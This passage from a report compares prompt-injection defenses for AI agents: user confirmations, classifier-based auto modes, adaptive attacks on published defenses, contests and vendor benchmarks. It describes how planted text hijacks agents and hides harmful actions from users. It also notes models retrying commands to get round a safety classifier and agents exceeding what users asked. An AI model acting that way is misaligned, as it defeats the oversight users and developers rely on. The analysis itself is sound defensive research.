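The policy helped GPT-5.6 Sol a great deal, especially with payments. It made little difference to Astra, which was already more careful, and did not change Astra's rate of data leaks. A policy that lists consequential actions is more likely to miss a leak than a payment, because a payment is easy to recognize as something to ask about, while a leak may happen in a step that looks routine, such as filling in a form.

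OpenAI's earlier estimate of how much confirmations help looks too generous. In its test of 100 typical tasks, an unprotected version of Operator made 13 mistakes, five of them severe or hard to reverse, such as emailing the wrong person. OpenAI reports that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90 percent. Operator asks for confirmation at close to the same rate, so the estimate may assume that users catch every mistake they are shown.

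### What users do when asked

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93 percent of these requests and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. By August the rate was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

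Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. Although some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, people evidently read the plans. A plan comes once, at a natural break in the work, whereas a developer may face dozens or hundreds of individual requests a day.

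Many users also turn the questions off. Anthropic found that 62 percent had at some point switched to a mode that skips permission checks or had told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Anthropic then measured how well people catch a dangerous request. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

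The study probably understates how well users catch dangerous commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, and Anthropic had an interest in showing that its automatic check does better. Part of the decline over a session could also be because the testers who reached 50 requests were the ones clicking fastest. Even if developers protecting their own work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half.

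The chance that a gate stops a harmful action is

q = a × r

where a is the chance that the system asks and r is the chance that the user refuses. With ChatGPT agent's 91 percent for a and the testers' 13.6 percent for r, q is about 12 percent. Raising a to 100 percent would increase q only to 13.6 percent. These figures come from different products, and a resignation letter is much easier to recognize as wrong than a shell command. But the calculation shows why a more reliable trigger is worth little if people don't read the request. A trigger that asks about everything may even lower r.

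### Leaving the burden on the user

Nassi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about a countdown, in which the assistant announces an action and carries it out after a short delay unless the user cancels. They left the countdown out of their estimate of how far Google could reduce the risk, because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack. They argue that most users are not security experts and can't be relied on to make up for a system's weaknesses. They recommend a countdown only for attacks that get past every other defense.

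Their estimate does include several measures that depend on the user, such as asking for approval before a second tool runs. They don't explain why they treat these differently from countdowns, but there is a good reason to. If the user has left the room, a confirmation gate holds the action back, while a countdown lets it go ahead. But a confirmation gate is not much better than a countdown if the user approves by reflex. They estimate that the full set of measures would lower the likelihood of the attacks from "very likely" to "unlikely", which may be too optimistic where the measures rely on approval.

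They also suggest telling users what the assistant has done and letting them reverse it, for example with a button that closes a window the assistant has opened. This works for calendar changes and home devices, but not for a leaked email, which nobody can take back.

### Replacing the question with a check

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, reviews Claude Code's actions. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans on August 14, 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it would also make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps.

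Auto mode lets harmless actions, such as reading files or editing them within the project, run without review. A classifier checks most other actions in two stages. The first stage is fast, gives a yes-or-no answer and errs toward blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about whether the user authorized it. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to confirm actions.

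The classifier reads the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations or the web pages and files Claude has read. An injected instruction therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and if Claude is misled, its explanations can't sway the classifier. Google's user instruction classifier, which did well in the calendar test, works in much the same way. A separate probe scans incoming text and warns Claude about anything that looks like an injection.

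In Anthropic's March tests, the full system blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. It missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted something the user had said too broadly, such as a vague request to clean up. Anthropic described auto mode as worse than reviewing every action carefully but much better than turning the checks off.

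However, few people review every action carefully. In the August study, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, while testers blocked 13.6 percent. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers stopped six that auto mode had allowed. Manual mode is more dependable about when it asks, since software rules decide that, but auto mode gives more protection because its decisions don't get worse as the session goes on.

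Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks Apollo shared, and Apollo then tried a second set that Anthropic had never seen. In that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and it missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. This is good evidence that the changes also helped against attacks Apollo had not shared. Across both sets, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

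An automatic check also works only if the agent accepts a refusal. OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. In a test without OpenAI's other safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a refusal 5 percent of the time, mostly by retrying nearly the same command, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

### The commissioned test

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test its models against prompt injection. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with attacks meant to steal data, commit fraud or phish for passwords. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

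This result is weak evidence about auto mode itself, because the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09 percent of the time even with no permission checks. That would be about two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models, so nearly all of the protection came from the models. The results for Codex are better evidence that an automatic check helps. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and 5.83 percent with Auto-review. OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

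The attacks were also static for every model in the test, because Trajectory Labs had tuned them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Ten runs of one scenario are not independent trials, and if only the 72 scenarios are counted, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4 percent for attacks of this kind. Willison called Anthropic's results "big claims" and wrote that he would love to believe the company had solved the problem.

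Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that on August 26, Rehberger reported success rates of about 60 to 80 percent against Opus 5 in auto mode in a small, targeted sample. The commissioned test was static, so it did not rule this out.

Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Auto mode may make that easier by showing users only a few requests a day, but the August study did not test whether people read requests more carefully when they are rare.

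## What tests across vendors show

In tests of several vendors or several defenses, the newest models resist prompt injection much better than the models of 2025 did. But the measured rates depend so heavily on the attacker that few of them are comparable. In one of Anthropic's tests, the same Claude model resisted every attack from one attacker but failed in 79 percent of the test cases against a stronger one.

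### Twelve defenses attacked again

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Ten are meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks. Some change the prompt, some train the model, some detect attacks, and two rely on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

The researchers tested eight of the defenses on AgentDojo. Their automated attacker was a language model that kept revising its text based on how the target behaved, for up to 800 queries. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of this attacker and AgentDojo's standard static attack against seven defenses on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's smaller GPT-5 Mini. The last column shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed.

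| Defense | Gemini, static | Gemini, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Ordinary tasks, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 | 75 |
| Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 | 39 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 | 59 |
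| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 | 58 |

Model Armor is a commercial detector from Google. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool call both times.

The eighth defense, Meta's SecAlign, is a model trained to resist injections. Its developers had reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time, but the adaptive attacker succeeded 96 percent of the time. The other four defenses were tested on different benchmarks. Attackers got past StruQ, which also relies on training, and Data Sentinel, a detector with a secret test, every time. They got past the two jailbreak defenses at least 98 percent of the time.

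The static test couldn't distinguish between defenses on GPT-5 Mini, because none of its attacks succeeded even without a defense. Under adaptive attack, the choice of model mattered more than most of the defenses. Attack success rates above 90 percent were typical for Gemini and for two models built on Meta's Llama, but the rate for GPT-5 Mini never went above 81 percent. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defenses that only change the prompt don't make a model more robust. Spotlighting, however, cut the rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75 to 47 percent, which doesn't fit that conclusion, although results varied a lot between runs and the test used only 80 cases. The researchers expect that a larger attack budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini too.

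Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of the twelve defenses they tested because the attack was guaranteed to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. These designs commit the agent to a plan before it reads outside text. The results are strong evidence against relying on prompts, detectors or narrow training alone, but not against rules enforced by ordinary software.

The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and report that people beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated attacker tried, the participants together succeeded on all 29, the best individual who tried them all on 75 percent, and the automated attacker on 69 percent. Most submissions still failed. Fewer than 1 percent worked against GPT-5 Mini with spotlighting, so the average alone would make that defense look excellent.

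### A contest among thirteen models

Gray Swan ran a larger contest in late 2025 with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from nine developers. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved an agent using specialized tools, 15 involved coding and eight involved an agent operating a graphical interface. The main results leave out four scenarios from a trial round.

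Participants planted text in one outside source, such as an email or a code file. To win, they usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without revealing it in the final answer to the user. In one scenario, the user asked an assistant to check for urgent mail, and participants had to make it mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Gray Swan hid the models' names so that participants couldn't seek out a model with a weak reputation.

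Overall, 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3 percent. Dziemian and colleagues later replayed up to 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models and two more. The table gives both rates as percentages where the paper states them.

| Model | Attempts in the contest | Replayed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3 | – |
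| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.8 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5 | 45 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 16 |
| Amazon Nova 1 Premier | – | 51 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | – | 53 |

The low rates in the first column understate how much an attacker could eventually achieve. Participants succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scored scenarios and against Opus 4.5 in 13. On every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants were not running out of attacks that worked.

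The success rates also leave out some harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, but only about half of those attempts also met the contest's conditions for the final answer. If an agent sent the hotel booking to the attacker and then told the user, the contest would usually count the attack as a failure.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to cause, information that real attackers seldom have. But the average includes attempts by beginners, and a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes. An expert with the same information could succeed more often than the rate in the table.

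The replayed attacks are the best evidence of how widely a single attack can work. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. None of those taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, so a vendor that tests only with attacks found on weaker models will overestimate its defense. One participant also supplied 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

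More capable models were not clearly safer. The correlation between scores on a hard science test and attack success was weak (r = −0.31) and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores but quite different attack success rates, so how a developer trains its models probably matters more than their general ability.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds of the contest in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Each developer that took part in the first contest received the attacks on its own models. That should help the developer improve those models, but it makes later results on the same attacks less informative.

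### Anthropic's changing tests

Anthropic has published injection results for many of its models, but it has repeatedly made its tests harder as the models improved. The table shows results from its computer-use test, in which Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, tries to hijack Claude while it operates a graphical interface. All figures are percentages for models with extended thinking and no added safeguards. The last column gives the share of test cases in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded.

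| Published with | Model | Success of one attempt | Cases broken within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 28.0 | 78.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 17.8 | 78.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7 | 0.46 | 7.1 |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | 7.14 | 50.0 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | 7.14 | 50.0 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 5 | 0.54 | 7.1 |

Anthropic wrote in its system card for Opus 4.5 that the model had exhausted the test, and it promised stronger attacks. For the Opus 4.6 card, in February 2026, Anthropic used a stronger version of the attacker, and the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 rose from zero to 78.6 percent although the model had not changed. This is the clearest break in the series. The Opus 4.6 card also confirms VentureBeat's figures for that model.

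Readers also can't tell how much of the fall from 17.8 percent for Opus 4.6 to 0.46 percent in the next card came from the model and how much from the test. Anthropic used the same attacker for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but no model appears in both this table and the earlier one.

Opus 4.8 then did much worse than Opus 4.7 on this test. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 mistakes harmless content for an injection less often and disrupts fewer legitimate tasks, so the company seems to have given up some robustness to make the model more useful. Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8, as Anthropic says. But if the tests in the two cards are comparable, as their identical figures for Opus 4.8 suggest, Opus 5 only returned to about the level of Opus 4.7.

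Anthropic's browser tests have changed even more. The rates below are again for models without added safeguards, and the rows after the first are for models with extended thinking.

| Test | Model | Attempts that succeeded, percent | Scenarios with a success, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0 | – |
| February 2026: 389 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Opus 4.5 | 6.4 | 18.8 |
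| | Opus 4.6 | 0.29 | 2.1 |
| May 2026: 129 environments built with professional attackers | Opus 4.7 | 40.0 | 78.3 |
| | Opus 4.8 | 31.5 | 62.8 |
| The same 129, run in Claude Cowork | Opus 4.8 | 31.5 | 62.8 |
| | Mythos 5 | 29.7 | 55.0 |
| | Opus 5 | 3.7 | 8.5 |

In the first test, a language model judged whether an attack had worked, and Anthropic warns that the model could count failed attacks as successes. Later tests used a program instead. Opus 4.8 scored near zero on the old automated test, so Anthropic hired professionals to find new attacks in more complex web pages. The 0.29 and 31.5 percent rates come from different tests, so the rise doesn't mean that Claude became a hundred times easier to hijack.

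The fall from 31.5 to 3.7 percent is more meaningful, because the environments stayed the same and Anthropic kept them out of training. But the professionals developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them on the later models. Anthropic acknowledges that these attacks may miss weaknesses specific to each later model. The test of Opus 5 was therefore closer to a static test than the professionals' involvement suggests.

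A model that does well on one prompt injection test may still do poorly on another. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on an external injection benchmark from Gray Swan, but attacks on the same model succeeded almost 30 percent of the time in the browser test.

Anthropic has since stopped using Gray Swan's older benchmark (ART) because its models were scoring close to the best possible result. On Gray Swan's newer benchmark, which has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, the chance that an attack would succeed within 15 attempts was 2.0 percent for Opus 5, 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 and 20.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol on a different set of Gray Swan attacks, seven points higher than on the newer benchmark.

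### What happens after many attempts

If each attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For Opus 4.6 in the computer-use test, this gives nearly 100 percent after 200 attempts, not the measured 78.6 percent.

The test's small size helps explain the gap. Anthropic later gave the number of test cases as 14, and 78.6 percent is 11 out of 14. Three cases therefore resisted all 200 attempts. If each case i has its own chance pᵢ, the expected share of cases broken is the average of

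1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k

over all the cases. Unless every case is equally hard, this average is lower than the simple formula predicts, because extra attempts on an easy case add little and extra attempts on a case that never fails add nothing.

Opus 5 is a more extreme example. Its rate of 0.54 percent comes to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 cases, where about 7.5 percent of attempts worked. The simple formula would predict that 66 percent of the cases fail within 200 attempts, but only 7 percent did. This matters to a vendor because a weakness confined to one kind of task is easier to find and contain than a small weakness across all tasks.

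Attempts can also depend on one another. An attacker who keeps revising one bad idea may fail 200 times for the same reason, so extra attempts help less than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than it predicts. Published averages don't separate these effects from differences between cases.

The formula is more accurate over a few attempts than over many. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7 percent after one attempt, 33.6 percent after ten and 63 percent after 100. The formula predicts 38 percent after ten, which is close, but 99 percent after 100, which is far too high. Anthropic later reported a rate of 16.5 percent for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts with indirect injections alone, so The Decoder's figures probably also include jailbreaks and direct attacks by users.

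### Gemini 4 and other recent models

Companies are hard to compare by their own publications. VentureBeat found in 2026 that Anthropic had published injection results for four settings with Opus 4.8, while OpenAI had published a single score for GPT-5.5, covering known attacks through connected apps. It found no injection results in Google's safety documents for its Gemini 3 models. Outside tests are therefore especially useful for Gemini, although many of the testers sell protection against the attacks they measure.

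PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests 22 models, including two versions of Gemini 4. PromptArmor is a security vendor that works on AI governance and assesses the risks of AI suppliers. It took realistic professional tasks from the GDPval benchmark and added attacks modeled on ones its staff had discovered. In one task, the agent analyzes a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. The attacks aim at outcomes such as data theft and ransomware. The table gives some of the attack success rates, with 95 percent margins of error.

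| Model | Attack success rate, percent |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4 ± 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3 ± 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6 ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0 ± 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 22.4 ± 5.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3 ± 6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3 ± 6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4 ± 4.0 |

Gemini 4 did best, up from Gemini 2.5 Pro's last place in the 2025 contest. The exact order at the top is uncertain because the margins of error for the two Gemini 4 models and GPT-6 Astra overlap. The published percentages fit 210 results per model, in which case Carbon's 2.4 percent would be only five successes.

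Newer models at two other companies also did much better than their predecessors. The rate fell about fourfold from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. This is probably a better guide to unfamiliar work than the 18-fold drop in OpenAI's own test, which used the same attacker as the training.

PromptArmor has a commercial reason to emphasize remaining weaknesses, and it advertises FrontierBreach as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Carbon. The benchmark's attacks also appear to be static, meaning that PromptArmor generates them from known attacks instead of adjusting them to each model. A determined attacker could therefore succeed more often than these rates suggest. The broad ranking is easier to trust than the individual figures, since Opus 5 was also much more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol on Gray Swan's benchmark.

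### From a model to a product

A product can be safer than its model because it adds other defenses. In the browser test of 129 scenarios, the number with a successful attack fell from 81 without safeguards to one with auto mode for Opus 4.8, from 71 to zero for Mythos 5 and from 11 to zero for Opus 5. The perfect browser result that The Decoder reported for Opus 5 therefore reflects both the model and auto mode.

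Neither figure describes every user's risk. Anthropic says Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work, always runs with at least the detector for incoming text, so no Cowork user faces the unprotected rate. Users who haven't turned on auto mode don't get the perfect result. The results published with Opus 4.8 give a rough idea of the risk between those extremes: safeguards without auto mode held successful attempts to 0.5 percent. Anthropic reported in 2025 that improved safeguards had cut the rate for Opus 4.5 from 8.0 to 1.4 percent.

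Safeguards helped much less in other settings. In the computer-use test, the detector lowered the attack success rate per attempt against Opus 4.8 from 7.1 to 5.1 percent, but the number of cases broken within 200 attempts rose from seven to eight. Anthropic attributes the increase to one success in a case that previously had none, so the detector probably didn't make the model less safe, though it also didn't stop persistent attackers.

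A product can also be less safe than a test of its model suggests. The test may use three tools, while the customer connects the assistant to mail, company files and a payment system. SearchLeak depended partly on flaws in Microsoft's ordinary software, which no test of a language model would have found. Vendors are also hard to compare, because Gray Swan's benchmark tests Claude without safeguards and other models through public services that may include them.

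Tests of whole products would avoid much of this confusion. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Gray Swan has organized a three-week bounty for attacks on production agents, meaning models and the software that vendors ship with them. Reflection is one of several AI companies paying for it.

### Why a quiet record proves little

Most publicly known injection attacks on major assistants are demonstrations by researchers. Aim, for instance, knew of no customers whom anyone had targeted with EchoLeak. This could mean that the defenses work, but the number of publicly known incidents is roughly

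attempts × share that succeed × share that someone notices × share that someone discloses

Suppose attackers make 100 attempts, 20 percent succeed, and victims notice and disclose one success in ten. The public hears of two incidents. It would also hear of two if attackers made 10,000 attempts, 2 percent succeeded, and victims noticed and disclosed one success in a hundred. The second case has 200 victims instead of 20, even though each attempt is a tenth as likely to succeed.

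Victims may well not notice most successful attacks. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants had to hide the harmful action from the user, and they did so thousands of times. Agents usually log their actions, but few people read long logs. A company that fixes a flaw on its own servers may also never learn whether anyone exploited it.

Attackers plant instructions on the open web. trackr.live describes a scan of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases associated with injections. The researchers treat their count as a lower bound because the scan can miss disguised text and text in languages other than English. The archive contains little from behind logins, so the scan provides almost no evidence about email, where many of the attacks on assistants begin. The scan counts planted text whether or not any assistant followed it.

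The small number of known incidents is some evidence, though weak, that large-scale theft is not yet common, since a campaign that emptied thousands of accounts would be hard to hide. But it is a poor basis for predicting how well a defense would work once attackers have more to gain from beating it.

### Two signs of narrowing

No published test is good at measuring both resistance to adaptive attack and how far an improvement carries over to unfamiliar attacks and tools.

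| Test | Evidence on adaptive attack | Evidence on unfamiliar attacks | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Strong: attackers adjusted to each defense | Good: low static rates did not carry over | Covers no 2026 models |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Strong: people attacked 13 models under the same rules | Good: replayed attacks across models | A single round shows no trend |
| Gray Swan's 2026 benchmark | Little: the attacks are fixed | Good: 28 new scenarios | Known attacks lose value as vendors train |
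| Anthropic's computer-use test | Good for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | None: the same 14 cases | Too few cases, and no firm link to 2025 |
| Anthropic's browser test | Partial: attackers adapted to Opus 4.7 | Good: environments kept out of training | The vendor runs it on its own models |
| FrontierBreach | Little: the attacks appear to be fixed | Good: long tasks from many professions | Few successes on the best models |

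The evidence suggests that resistance to adaptive attacks has improved, but unevenly. Adaptive attackers succeeded in half of the computer-use cases against Opus 4.8 and in only one of 14 against Opus 5. But Opus 4.7 had already done about as well as Opus 5, and the improvement since 2025 can't be measured because the attackers changed between tests. Gemini 4's low attack success rates come from a test that provides little evidence about adaptive attacks.

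The evidence that defenses transfer to new settings is better. FrontierBreach's tasks differ greatly from a calendar invitation or a simulated inbox, and the newest models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all had attack success rates of 10 percent or less on them. Defenses that had only learned a list of known attacks would probably have done worse. Mythos 5's browser results are the main reason not to assume that a good score in one setting will carry over to every other setting.

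A more convincing test would attack old and new models at the same time, in new scenarios, with the same budget. Anthropic came close to this with a one-week bounty in May 2026. Experts attacked several vendors' models in 12 scenarios, and Gray Swan hid the models' names. When Anthropic published its results for Opus 5, it was still setting up the bounty for that model. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026), an article in the trade publication eSecurity Planet, presents an adaptive method from a study of 14 models that isolates one variable at a time.
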